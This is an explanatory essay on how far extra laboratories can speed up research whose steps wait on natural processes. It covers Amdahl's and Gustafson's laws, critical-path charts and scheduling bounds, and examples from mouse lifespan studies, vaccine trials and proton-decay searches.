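# Experiments whose duration is set by nature, and how far more laboratories can speed up research

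## Why more laboratories do not always bring answers sooner

Some experiments cannot finish until a natural process does, such as cells dividing, a crystal growing or an animal ageing. More staff and buildings shorten many other delays in research, but not the wait for these processes. Any estimate of how much faster a research programme would go with many more laboratories therefore has to account for how much of its time is spent on that waiting.

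A fixed-duration step in research is one whose length is set by a physical or biological process and does not fall when more laboratories run it. One example is testing whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice. *A Standardized Protocol for Mouse Longevity Studies in Preclinical Drug Development* (Zhavoronkov, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends about 250 mice per group and up to 36 months of housing. Most of that time is the length of a mouse's life. In the cohort of untreated mice in *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (Strong, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), nine in ten had died by the age of about 1,070 days, a little under three years. The review *Antiaging agents* gives four years as the upper end for such studies. A thousand laboratories would need the same three years as one, because none of them can make a mouse age faster.

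### Latency and throughput

Adding laboratories can increase the throughput of research without reducing its latency. Latency is the calendar time from starting an experiment to having its answer, and throughput is the number of experiments finished per unit of time. An animal house that runs one lifespan test at a time has a latency of three years and a throughput of one test every three years. A thousand such houses finish about 333 tests a year. If they staggered their starts evenly, a result would come out roughly every 26 hours, but each test would still take three years.

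The US National Institute on Aging's Interventions Testing Program tests compounds in mice at three sites. According to the Jackson Laboratory's *What makes us live longer… and how do we know?* (2026), scientists propose compounds, a committee picks the year's strongest proposals, and short pilot studies follow. All three sites then start the main test at the same time and follow the mice across their lives. Zhavoronkov and colleagues report that the programme had started 108 lifespan studies by August 2024, or about five a year since its first cohort in 2004, which is many for experiments this slow. But results for the six drugs in the 2021 cohort still depended on how long the mice lived, and Strong and colleagues published them in September 2025. Having three sites gives the programme more mice and some protection against a result peculiar to one site, but it doesn't bring the results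 sooner.

More capacity sometimes shortens the wait for an answer. If an experiment consists of 1,000 separate one-hour measurements, one instrument running day and night needs about six weeks, and ten instruments need about four days. *The convergent laboratory* (2026), a paper on automated chemistry, describes a team that tested 30 catalysts in parallel in two hours. Extra laboratories also help when an experiment has not started because every bench is busy. Additional capacity raises throughput whenever there are enough experiments to fill it, but it brings a given answer sooner only if the work can be divided or is waiting for a free laboratory.

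Computer engineers know the same asymmetry between latency and bandwidth, their usual term for throughput. Patterson (2004), in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, compared disks, memory, networks and processors over 20 to 25 years. Bandwidth had improved by 120 to 2,200 times, latency by only 4 to 20 times. Some of the reasons also apply to laboratories. Lower latency raises bandwidth, because a disk that spins faster also delivers more data per second, but higher bandwidth does not lower latency. Similarly, a quicker assay lets one bench do more in a year, but a second bench does not make each assay faster. Patterson also points out that queues help bandwidth but hurt latency. A laboratory with a permanent backlog wastes no bench time, but its customers wait longer. An old networking saying, which the blog post *Bountiful Bandwidth Lagging Latency* (2007) reproduces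 from Patterson's article on the subject, is that money can cure bandwidth problems but latency is harder, because the speed of light is fixed.

The comparison is imperfect because disk makers cut latency by spinning the disk faster, while a biologist cannot speed up a mouse's biology. The biologist has to change the experiment instead, for example by using a shorter-lived animal or measuring something that shows up earlier. Researchers then need evidence on whether the new experiment still answers the original question.

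### A programme of three steps

Most research programmes mix steps that can run side by side with steps that cannot. A small invented example is enough to define the terms. A team wants to treat a disease in mice and plans three steps:

- Step A finds the right dose of a drug and takes four months.
- Step B finds the best way to deliver the drug and takes two months.
- Step C treats diseased mice for six months, with the dose from A and the delivery method from B.

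Assume that a laboratory runs one step at a time. (Real laboratories run several at once, so "a laboratory" here means one slot for an experiment.) A single laboratory then needs 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 calendar months to finish the programme. This time is called the total work, written T1.

With two laboratories, A and B run together. B finishes early, but C cannot start until A is done, so the programme takes 4 + 6 = 10 months. The chain from A to C is the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Its length, T∞, is the shortest time the programme can take, even with unlimited laboratories, so a third laboratory would stand empty. The speed-up is T1 divided by the time the programme takes with the available laboratories, and it can never exceed 12/10, or 1.2.

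A and B also form a round, which is a set of experiments chosen together before any of their results are known. C belongs to a second round because its design depends on what A and B find. A programme's serial depth is the number of rounds it needs because later experiments depend on earlier results, and here it is two. Unlike the critical path, which is measured in months, serial depth is a count of decisions. A single lifespan test has a serial depth of one but lasts three years, far longer than a programme of ten one-day rounds.

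Suppose the team wants to try 30 doses in step A instead of one, each in its own four-month experiment. The total work rises to 30 × 4 + 2 + 6 = 128 months, but the critical path is still ten months and the depth is still two. The largest possible speed-up therefore rises from 1.2 to 12.8, which a team with 31 laboratories could reach. Extra laboratories help this broader programme far more, even though its answer arrives no earlier than the narrow programme's.

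In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use Sudoku to distinguish "wide" problems from "deep" ones in machine learning. An easy puzzle is wide because a solver can fill in many blanks independently, while a hard one is deep because each blank depends on the others. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much computation in total as solving one hard puzzle, but only the easy ones go faster with more processors. They also caution that a problem that is serial in general may still have a parallel solution in most practical cases, or an approximate parallel solution that is good enough. This applies to laboratories too, since how much of a research programme must be done in sequence depends partly on how its planners choose to approach the question.

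### Amdahl's law

The usual formula for the limit comes from computing. Take the one-laboratory time as 1. Let s be the serial fraction, the share of that time that lies on the critical path, so that s = T∞/T1. Let N be the number of laboratories. The serial share takes s however many laboratories there are. The remaining work, 1 − s, spreads over N laboratories and takes (1 − s)/N. Adding the two gives the new duration, and dividing the old duration by it gives the speed-up S(N):

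S(N) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If 10% of the work is serial, no number of laboratories can make the programme more than 10 times as fast, and if 25% is serial, the limit is 4 times.

| Serial fraction s | 10 laboratories | 100 laboratories | 1,000 laboratories | Ceiling 1/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.99 | 4 |
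| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 9.6 | 67 | 167 | 200 |

When s is large, most of the speedup comes from the first laboratories added. If s is 25%, ten laboratories achieve about three quarters of the maximum possible speedup, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds almost nothing.

The formula slightly underestimates the speed-up for small numbers of laboratories. In the three-step programme, s is 10/12, and with two laboratories the formula gives a speed-up of 1.09, while the true figure is 1.2. The formula is too low because it adds time for step B to the critical path, although the second laboratory does B during A. The maximum speed-up is the same either way.

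The law is named after Gene Amdahl, who was a computer designer at IBM when he argued against building machines from many processors (Amdahl, 1967). About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for "data management housekeeping". That share had hardly changed in ten years, and the work looked sequential. Amdahl thought a special-purpose system might halve the share but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third. From this he derived an upper limit of five to seven times the sequential rate, which matches 1/s for a serial share of 20% or a little less. The editors who reprinted the paper in 2007 noted that it has no equations, so the formula is other people's summary of his argument.

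Amdahl also concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. The three-step programme works the same way. Once the team has two laboratories, adding a hundred more saves no time, but a method that cut step C from six months to three would save three months.

### Gustafson's reply

For two decades, people used Amdahl's law to argue against building highly parallel computers. Denning (1988) recounts in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that in 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could write a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel processor than on a single one. Under Amdahl's law, Karp was in effect betting that practical programs are at least half a percent serial.

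Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories, for three physical simulations with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula allows only about 110 to 200 times for those shares. Gustafson explained that people with a bigger machine solve a larger problem, using a finer grid or more time steps, until the program again takes as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the work therefore grows with the machine, while the serial part stays roughly constant.

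Under Gustafson's law, the speed-up on N processors is s′ + (1 − s′)N. Here s′ is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine, whereas Amdahl's s is the serial share of the running time on a single processor. The two laws seem to conflict if s and s′ are confused. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the laws are mathematically identical and that the dispute came from misreading them.

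In a laboratory example of Amdahl's case, a team spends one year breeding a strain of mice and then three years testing about 1,000 compounds on cells from those mice, one compound a day. In a single laboratory this takes four years, a quarter of which is serial if we ignore the length of the last one-day test. With 100 laboratories, the testing takes 11 days and the whole programme just over a year, a speed-up of 3.9.

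In Gustafson's version, the team still works for four years but uses its 100 laboratories to test 100,000 compounds. Breeding still takes one year, and one laboratory would need 300 more to do the tests, so the speed-up is 301/4, or about 75. Gustafson's formula gives the same number, 0.25 + 0.75 × 100. Amdahl's does too if s is 1/301, the fraction of the single laboratory's time spent on breeding.

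Which figure matters depends on the question. The ceiling of 4 applies when estimating how soon we will know whether a particular drug works, because the size of that programme is fixed, while 75 is the better figure for estimating how many compounds the field can get through in four years. A speed-up of 75 is easily misread as meaning that results arrive 75 times sooner than they would have in the original, smaller programme. The larger programme can still bring results sooner indirectly, because a search through 100,000 compounds may turn up a good one that a search through 1,000 would have missed, and the team may then need fewer rounds.

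### Why the question is live

Even if laboratories and scientific reasoning both become plentiful, research will still be limited partly by waiting. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how the microbiologist José Penadés gave an unpublished problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent, in 2024. Within two days, its top-ranked explanation was the hypothesis that Penadés's team had spent most of a decade working to prove. Laboratories are expanding and getting faster too. Carnegie Mellon University has a shared robotic facility of 60,000 square feet with more than 80 major instruments, according to *The convergent laboratory*, and Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Checking is still slow in many fields. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing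 the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, observes that a candidate proof in mathematics costs almost nothing to verify, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, published in September 2026. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited through online panels and may have included too many heavy users of AI. Its figures also don't separate backlogs caused by a lack of capacity from those caused by slow experiments. More laboratories would clear a backlog caused by too few benches, robots or technicians, but each hypothesis about ageing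 in mice would still take about three years to test.

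## Charting a research programme and computing the limit

Extra laboratories can speed up a programme by at most T1/T∞, the total work divided by the length of the critical path. Both quantities come from a chart of the programme's steps. Engineers have drawn such charts since the late 1950s, when the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed the critical-path method for building and maintaining chemical plants. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes the method, and most of it applies to research.

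### Drawing the chart

Kelley and Walker keep planning apart from scheduling. The planner first lists the jobs and works out the order that the technology imposes on them, and only then puts dates on them. For each job the planner asks what immediately precedes it, what immediately follows it and what can go on at the same time. For a research programme the procedure is:

1. List every step, including waits that happen outside the laboratory.
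2. Draw an arrow from step A to step B wherever B cannot start without A's result.
3. Beside each step, write how long it takes in one laboratory and the shortest time it could take with as many laboratories as it can use.
4. Add up all the one-laboratory times. The sum is T1.
5. Add up the shortest times along each chain of arrows from start to finish. The largest sum is T∞.

Planners easily forget the waits outside the laboratory. Kelley and Walker treat deliveries and the authorisation of funds as jobs like any other. In biomedicine, a planner would add ethics approval. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites average approval times of 50 to 138 days.

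The arrows should show only which steps depend on which others. Kelley and Walker advise against drawing three jobs one after another just because they share a crew, since the crew could do them in six different orders and the chart would show only one. In a research chart, such an arrow also makes T∞ too long, because a second laboratory would remove the conflict. Leaving out a real arrow makes T∞ too short. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, part of a US government guide to auditing schedules, suggests checking the float, which is how long a step can slip before it delays the finish. An implausibly large float often means that an arrow is missing.

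For the times in step 3, Kelley and Walker give each job a "normal" duration and a "crash" duration, the shortest that extra workers or equipment can achieve. Many jobs can take any length of time between the two. Answering audience questions, Kelley gave concrete as an exception, because ordinary concrete sets and cures slowly, quick-setting concrete does so fast, and no option falls in between. Fixed-duration research steps are similar in that only a different method changes their length. The chart should therefore show the shortest time for the method the team plans to use, and should be redrawn if the method changes.

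The exercise can turn up things that experienced people miss. DuPont tried it on a $10 million plant with 393 jobs and 156 design and delivery constraints. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Seven deliveries were also critical, and three of those were missing from the list made by the company's ordinary schedulers. At DuPont's works in Louisville, better planning cut the average maintenance shutdown from 125 hours to 93. The method's inventors reported these results themselves, and the company knew the steps of the work well. A research team has to guess some of its steps, so its chart is a forecast and will need redrawing.

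### An invented programme

The following programme is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A team wants a drug that lengthens the lives of mice. It first screens compounds on cells, in 20 independent batches of two weeks each. Chemists then improve the best compounds in five rounds. Each round consists of three independent four-week tasks, and its design depends on the results of the round before. Finally, the team tests four finished candidates in mice, each in its own 150-week batch.

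| Step | Needs the result of | Time in one laboratory | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell screen | – | 20 × 2 = 40 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Optimisation | Cell screen | 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 weeks | 5 × 4 = 20 weeks |
| Mouse lifespan test | Optimisation | 4 × 150 = 600 weeks | 150 weeks |
| Whole programme | | T1 = 700 weeks | T∞ = 172 weeks |

The largest possible speed-up is 700/172, or 4.07, and the serial fraction is 172/700, or about 25%. As before, "a laboratory" means one slot for an experiment.

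### Bounds for a given number of laboratories

T∞ assumes as many laboratories as the programme can use. With fewer, steps have to queue. Kelley and Walker mention a project whose schedule called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to eight people lengthened the critical path by about 20%. For N laboratories, the duration T_N lies between two bounds:

max(T1/N, T∞) ≤ T_N ≤ T∞ + (T1 − T∞)/N

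The lower bound combines two limits. N laboratories get through at most N weeks of work in a calendar week, so four laboratories need at least 700/4 = 175 weeks for the invented programme. The programme also cannot finish before its longest chain does, however many laboratories work on it.

The upper bound holds if no laboratory stands idle while a step is ready to start, a policy that computer scientists call greedy scheduling. Graham (1966) showed in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* that there is then a chain of tasks, each of which had to wait for the one before, such that whenever one processor is idle, another is working on a task in the chain. In a research programme, the chain ends with the step that finished last. If some laboratory was idle before that step started, then at the latest such time something the step depended on must still have been running, or the idle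 laboratory would have started the step. That earlier step goes before it in the chain, and repeating the search from its start extends the chain backwards until no earlier idle time remains.

The steps in the chain had to follow one another, so together they last at most T∞. Idle time occurs only while one of them is running, and at least one laboratory is busy then, so the idle time of all the laboratories adds up to at most (N − 1) × T∞. Over the whole programme, the laboratories' time is N × T_N, and it consists of work and idleness:

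N × T_N ≤ T1 + (N − 1) × T∞

Dividing by N gives the upper bound. Kim (2011) counts idle time this way in *Speedup Versus Efficiency in Parallel Systems*, slides on the paper of the same name by Eager, Zahorjan and Lazowska (1989). Stony Brook University's *CSE613 lecture 5* credits a slightly looser bound, T1/N + T∞, to Graham and to Brent. In *Homework 5*, Amarasinghe, Leiserson and Ragan-Kelley (2021) ask MIT students to prove the tighter bound.

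The upper bound is Amdahl's law in another form. Dividing T1 by the bound gives 1/(s + (1 − s)/N), with s = T∞/T1 as before. This is therefore the smallest speed-up that a programme without needless idleness can have with N laboratories, and the true figure may be much higher.

All this assumes that laboratories are interchangeable and that handing work from one to another takes no time. The order of work also affects how long it takes. In Graham's example, two processors share two tasks of length 1 and one of length 2. They finish at time 2 if the long task starts at once and at time 3 if it starts last. A team with a choice should usually start its longest experiments first. Graham also proved that adding a processor can lengthen a schedule when processors pick tasks from a fixed priority list. Going from two processors to three can lengthen it by up to a third. A research manager can avoid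 this delay by checking the plan before expanding and reordering the list if necessary.

### How long the invented programme takes

| Laboratories | Screen | Optimisation | Lifespan test | Total weeks | Speed-up | Bounds on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 600 | 700 | 1.00 | 700–700 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 300 | 360 | 1.94 | 350–436 |
| 3 | 14 | 20 | 300 | 334 | 2.10 | 233–348 |
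| 4 | 10 | 20 | 150 | 180 | 3.89 | 175–304 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 150 | 174 | 4.02 | 172–225 |
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 150 | 172 | 4.07 | 172–198 |

Four laboratories already reach 96% of the largest possible speed-up, and adding sixteen more saves only eight weeks in total. A third laboratory saves only 26 weeks, because three laboratories still need two rounds to get through four batches of mice, but a fourth saves another 154. Stopping at three because the third saved so little time would therefore miss most of the benefit.

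Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only 2.3 for four laboratories. The true speed-up is 3.9, because all four are busy with mice for most of the critical path.

Eager and colleagues found that the number of processors that gives the most benefit for its cost is close to T1/T∞, which is about four for the invented programme. They also proved that the percentage of processor time in use and the percentage of the maximum speed-up achieved always add up to more than 100%. Four laboratories would be in use 97% of the time and achieve 96% of the maximum speed-up. Twenty would achieve 100% of it but be in use only 20% of the time. The extra laboratories may still be worth paying for if saving eight weeks matters enough.

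The bounds can also be used in reverse, to estimate T1/T∞ from measured running times without measuring T1 or T∞. In the homework by Amarasinghe and colleagues, a program takes 100 seconds on 4 processors and 10 seconds on 64, which shows that T1/T∞ lies between 37 and 105. Someone with records of similar research programmes at a small and a large institute could try the same calculation, though two research programmes are rarely as alike as two runs of a computer program.

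### Common mistakes

Counting only the steps that must run alone understates the serial part. Gunther (2011), in *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds*, discusses a program of 18 equal tasks with a critical path nine tasks long, which limits the speed-up to 2. Counting only the four tasks that must run alone would give a limit of 18/4, or 4.5. In the invented programme, every step can run alongside others, so this method would give a serial part of zero and an unlimited speed-up.

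Another common mistake is to measure the serial fraction in labour rather than elapsed time. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, supposes that about 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is insight that has to come in sequence, and concludes from Amdahl's law that AI could speed up science about tenfold. A project might have nine weeks of routine work, one week of hard thinking and a 40-week wait for mice that need hardly any attention. The serial share is about 10% of the labour but 41 of the 50 weeks, which limits the speedup to about 1.2 times. Liang acknowledges that the model covers only cognitive effort and that clinical trials would still take years, so the tenfold figure is best read as a limit on saving labour.

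Shares of spending are misleading in the same way. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost and duration of each stage of developing a new drug. It estimates that phase 3, the large trials before a company applies for approval, takes 68% of the direct spending up to approval but only 22% of the calendar time. Review by the US Food and Drug Administration takes 2% of the money and 14% of the time. If the review were the only step that could not go faster, its share of spending would give a maximum speed-up of about 50 times, while its share of time would give about 7.

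Some estimates use no definite unit. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, divides the obstacles to progress into a pie chart with slices such as insight, routine labour, experiments and capital. If AI can deal with 30% of the obstacles in commercial aviation, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to about 1.4 times. Duraisamy offers this as a simple mental model and admits that the slices overlap. The conclusion that aviation will not speed up tenfold may well be right, but the 1.4 figure can be used to forecast dates only if the slices are shares of calendar time.

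Even with the right unit, a team can spend effort speeding up a step that does not delay the programme. Suppose it cuts one of the three tasks in each optimisation round from four weeks to one. A single laboratory saves 15 weeks over the five rounds. Three or more laboratories save nothing, because the other two tasks still take four weeks each. The value of a faster method depends on how many laboratories there are. Halving the length of a screening batch saves 20 weeks with one laboratory but only one week with twenty.

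Shortening a step on the critical path can also make a different path critical. Suppose the programme also needs a 60-week toxicity study, which can run alongside the lifespan test. At first the study doesn't affect T∞, because it has 90 weeks of float. If the team then replaces the lifespan test with an early measurement that takes 30 weeks, that step becomes 120 weeks shorter, but T∞ falls by only 90 weeks, from 172 to 82, because the toxicity study is now the longest step. When Kelley and Walker's audience asked about this, Walker replied that compressing a schedule adds critical paths. GAO's *Critical Path Management* advises managers to recalculate the path after every progress update and to monitor steps that are nearly critical.

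Something like this has already happened in mathematics. According to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), AI now produces candidate results at scale, and the limiting work has become formalisation, independent review and correction. *Scaling Science* (2026) predicts that the bottleneck in experimental science will shift to evaluation and physical feedback as hypotheses become quicker to generate. An estimate of T∞ made before such a change is of little use for planning the programme afterwards.

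Using average durations causes a subtler error. Suppose a step needs the results of two experiments that run side by side, each equally likely to take four or eight months. Each takes six months on average, but both finish in four months only a quarter of the time, so the average wait is seven months. With ten such experiments, it is almost exactly eight. Kelley and Walker criticised the US Navy's planning system, PERT, for using average durations, which makes every date come out too early. Adding laboratories makes the error larger, because more experiments then run side by side and the next step has to wait for the slowest.

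The last mistake is to quote a ratio when the question is about weeks. A speed-up of 4.07 compares unlimited laboratories with one. A team that already has four laboratories would go from 180 weeks to 172 with unlimited laboratories, a speed-up of 1.05. The ratio can also fall when a programme improves. If better compounds let the team screen 10 batches instead of 20, T1 drops to 680 weeks and the largest speed-up falls from 4.07 to 3.95, although the team has less work to do and the result comes no later.

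Published speed-ups often combine gains in throughput with reductions in latency. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, each of which would have taken half a day by hand. That is about 40 times the throughput, but the system handled 16 samples in parallel, so latency may have fallen much less.

### What a tenfold speed-up requires

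More laboratories are only one way to save time. Better instruments, automation and AI may speed up different steps by different amounts, and the planner needs to combine them. Take the steps on the critical path as the programme runs today, and let f₁, f₂ and so on be their shares of its present duration. If step i becomes sᵢ times as fast, it takes up fᵢ/sᵢ of the old duration. Provided the path stays where it is, the overall speed-up is

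S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)

The overall speed-up is a weighted harmonic mean of the individual speed-ups. It stays close to the smallest speed-ups unless the steps they apply to are very short, whereas an ordinary average can be far too high. Hebenstreit and colleagues model a 36-month biomedical project with 24 months of cognitive work, nine months of laboratory work that machines could speed up, and three months of waiting for biological processes. They assume advanced AI makes the cognitive work 100 times as fast and the laboratory work 25 times as fast. The three parts then take 0.24, 0.36 and 3 months, or 3.6 months in all, so the project goes 10 times as fast. The ordinary weighted average of 100, 25 and 1 would be 73. The wait's share of the project rises from 8% to 83%.

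That tenfold figure depends mostly on the assumption that three of the twelve laboratory months are spent waiting. If six were, the figure would be 5.6, and if all twelve were, 2.9. The assumed speed of the laboratory work matters less. Seven of the eight senior researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed thought a 25-fold speedup was too high for running experiments, but even with a fivefold speedup of the laboratory work, the project would go seven times as fast.

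A general rule follows. Let w be the share of present calendar time that consists of waits nobody shortens, and let everything else become a times as fast. Then

S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/a)

Even if everything else took no time, the speed-up S would be 1/w, so a tenfold speed-up requires the untouched waits to be at most 10% of present calendar time. In practice the limit is lower, because other work always takes some time. If the rest goes 100 times as fast, the waits can be at most 9.1% of the present duration, and at 25 times they can be at most 6.25%. If the rest goes only 10 times as fast, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if there are no untouched waits.

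"Present calendar time" means the duration with the laboratories the programme has now, which is usually much shorter than T1. In the invented programme with four laboratories, the lifespan test takes 150 of the 180 weeks, so removing every other step would make the programme only 1.2 times as fast. The test is only 21% of T1, so using T1 instead could suggest that a nearly fivefold gain is possible without shortening the test. To go ten times as fast, the team would have to finish in 18 weeks, so it would need an answer about lifespan in less time than the optimisation alone takes today.

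## Which waits shrink when more specimens are tested

Charting a research programme requires knowing the shortest possible time for each step. When a step is mostly waiting, that time depends on what the team is waiting for. Some year-long waits would shrink to weeks if the team tested enough specimens at once, while others would hardly change.

### Three kinds of wait

Queues and handling are the easiest waits to remove. A sample sits in a freezer until a microscope is free, and nothing that matters to the result happens to it in the meantime. If the experiment would come out the same without the wait, more capacity helps, sometimes by more than one would expect. Suppose jobs reach an instrument at random, take a random length of time that averages one day, and keep the instrument busy 90% of the time. Standard queueing theory then gives an average wait of nine days before a job starts.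 If a second instrument shares the queue, the average wait falls to about six hours.

Other waits are for chance events, such as an infection or a radioactive decay. A team can recognise such a wait by asking whether replacing the specimen with a fresh one halfway through would change the expected remaining wait. If it would not, the old specimen had made no progress towards the event, and testing two specimens at once will halve the average wait for the first event.

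If replacing a specimen with a fresh one partway through would set the experiment back, the team is waiting for change to build up in the specimen. For example, embryos develop, tissues age, and metals slowly stretch under load (creep) or crack under repeated loading (fatigue). Testing more specimens barely shortens the wait, because each one has to go through the same change. Only waits of this kind fix how long a step takes.

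One experiment can involve all three. Chen (2023), in *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test*, describes an electronics industry standard that calls for running three lots of 77 chips each for 1,000 hours without a failure. A laboratory with only 77 sockets would need 3,000 hours to run the lots one after another. Buying enough sockets to run them together would cut that to 1,000 hours. Whether testing more chips could shorten the remaining 1,000 hours depends on why the chips fail. Testing 2,310 chips for 100 hours would be just as informative if they fail by chance, but not if they wear out.

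### The arithmetic of chance events

The hazard, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that a specimen still intact, or an animal still alive, fails or dies. The same arithmetic works for infections. If λ is constant, N specimens produce about Nλ events per unit of time, so collecting E events takes about

t = E/(Nλ)

If a vaccine trial needs 150 infections and 1% of participants catch the disease each year, the trial takes a year with 15,000 people, half a year with 30,000, and about five weeks with 150,000. The COVID-19 vaccine trials relied on this arithmetic.

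Enrolling more people cannot shorten the lag before a treatment starts to act. If the vaccine takes six weeks to give protection, infections during those weeks don't show whether it works. The three trials then take 58, 32 and 11 weeks, so enrolling ten times as many people makes the trial only about five times as fast. The lag corresponds to the serial work in Amdahl's law.

The formula applies when only a small share of the specimens has had the event by the end of the test. When the share is large, extra specimens can help even more. Vlcek, Hendricks and Zaretsky (2003) cite an example with a constant hazard in *Monte Carlo Simulation of Sudden Death Bearing Testing*, in which waiting for 10 of 20 specimens to fail takes only 24% as long as waiting for 10 of 10. Doubling the number of specimens makes this test about four times as fast because the team no longer has to wait for the longest-lived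 ones.

The number of events needed depends on the precision the team wants. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, explains that the uncertainty of an estimated failure rate shrinks with the square root of the number of failures, regardless of how many units are tested, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. With 150 events, the uncertainty is about 8%. A team that doubles its specimens can reach the same precision in half the time, or wait just as long, collect 300 events and reduce the uncertainty to about 6%.

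### Watching protons instead of waiting

Searches for proton decay are an extreme case. Several theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons decay, with an average lifetime of more than 10³⁰ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. As *Understanding the impact of nuclear effects on proton decay searches* (2026) explains, physicists therefore built huge water tanks to monitor very many protons. A kiloton of water contains about 3.3 × 10³² of them. If the average lifetime were 10³³ years, one proton in that kiloton would decay about every three years.

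The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan holds 50 kilotons of water. Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020), in *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0*, searched its data from April 1996 to May 2018 for proton decays, using up to 27.2 kilotons of the water. The exposure, the mass of water multiplied by the observing time, was 450 kiloton-years. They found no decays into a positron and a neutral pion, and concluded with 90% confidence that the proton's lifetime for this decay is above 2.4 × 10³⁴ years.

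A short calculation comes close to their figure. The exposure was 1.5 × 10³⁵ proton-years, and the analysis would have recognised about 38% of decays. If an average of 2.3 recognised decays were expected, the probability of seeing none would be 10%. Multiplying 1.5 × 10³⁵ by 0.38 and dividing by 2.3 gives about 2.5 × 10³⁴ years.

The limit has grown almost in proportion to the exposure. In *Search for Proton Decay via p→e+π0 in a Large Water Cherenkov*, Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues obtained a limit of 1.6 × 10³³ years from 25.5 kiloton-years. A later paper from the same experiment, *Search for Proton Decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0* (2009), gives 8.2 × 10³³ years for 140.9 kiloton-years. When Takenaka and colleagues increased the exposure by about half, from 306 to 450 kiloton-years, the limit also rose by half.

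Super-Kamiokande's successor, Hyper-Kamiokande, will have 188 kilotons of usable water, according to the *Latin American HECAP Physics Briefing Book 2025* (2026). It could collect 450 kiloton-years in 2.4 years, compared with 22 years for Super-Kamiokande. But the extra capacity takes time to build. The project officially began in January 2020, and *The Hyper-Kamiokande experiment* (2025) gives a target of starting operations by the end of 2027.

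A longer time can also make up for a smaller sample. *The Final Frontier for Proton Decay* (2024) proposes looking for the damage that decaying protons would have left in old minerals. One kilogram of a billion-year-old mineral has the same exposure as a megaton of water watched for a year. The proposal assumes that the damage forms readable tracks and that these survive over geological time.

More specimens also produce more false alarms. Takenaka and colleagues expected only 0.59 in 22 years for the decay they searched for. A decay into a positron and an invisible particle is harder to distinguish, because neutrinos from the atmosphere cause many events that look similar. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) reports a limit of only 1.7 × 10³³ years for that decay from 401 kiloton-years, about 14 times lower than the limit for the decay Takenaka and colleagues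 studied. When false alarms accumulate along with the exposure, their random scatter grows with the square root of the exposure, and so does the limit. Doubling the limit then takes four times as much water or time.

### Parallel replica dynamics

The same arithmetic can speed up computer simulations of atoms. An atom in a solid vibrates in place for a long time and then suddenly hops. In the 1990s, simulations that followed every vibration could cover only nanoseconds. Dividing a small group of atoms among many processors did not help much, because the processors spent their time exchanging data.

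Voter (1998), in *Parallel replica method for dynamics of infrequent events*, instead gave each processor a copy of the whole system with different random velocities. When a hop occurs in one copy, the program stops all of them and advances the simulation clock by the sum of their running times. It then runs the copy that hopped briefly on a single processor, until the system's behavior no longer depends on how it entered the new state, and gives every processor a copy of that state. The times can be added because the hazard is constant, so a system that has already vibrated for a nanosecond is no closer to its next hop than one that has just settled.

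Voter tested the method on a missing atom in a copper surface at 500 kelvin. Over 600 hops, the average time between hops was 0.798 nanoseconds with 15 processors and 0.803 with one, a difference well within the error. The 15 processors simulated 14 times as much time per hour of computing as one did, an efficiency of 92%. At 450 kelvin, with less frequent checks for hops, the efficiency rose to 96%, because hops were rarer and the processors could run longer without interruption.

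The method's speed-up is also limited. After each hop, one processor had to run alone for 2 picoseconds, and the average time between hops was about 800 picoseconds, so the speed-up could not have exceeded about 400 times even with unlimited processors. *A Generalized Parallel Replica Dynamics* (2014) adds that there is no speed-up if the system usually leaves a state before settling in it.

### Counting in device-hours

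Engineers use the same reasoning to test product reliability. According to NIST, if the hazard is constant, running one tool for 1,000 hours is equivalent to running 10 tools for 100 hours each. Only the total running time matters, which engineers count in device-hours for electronic parts.

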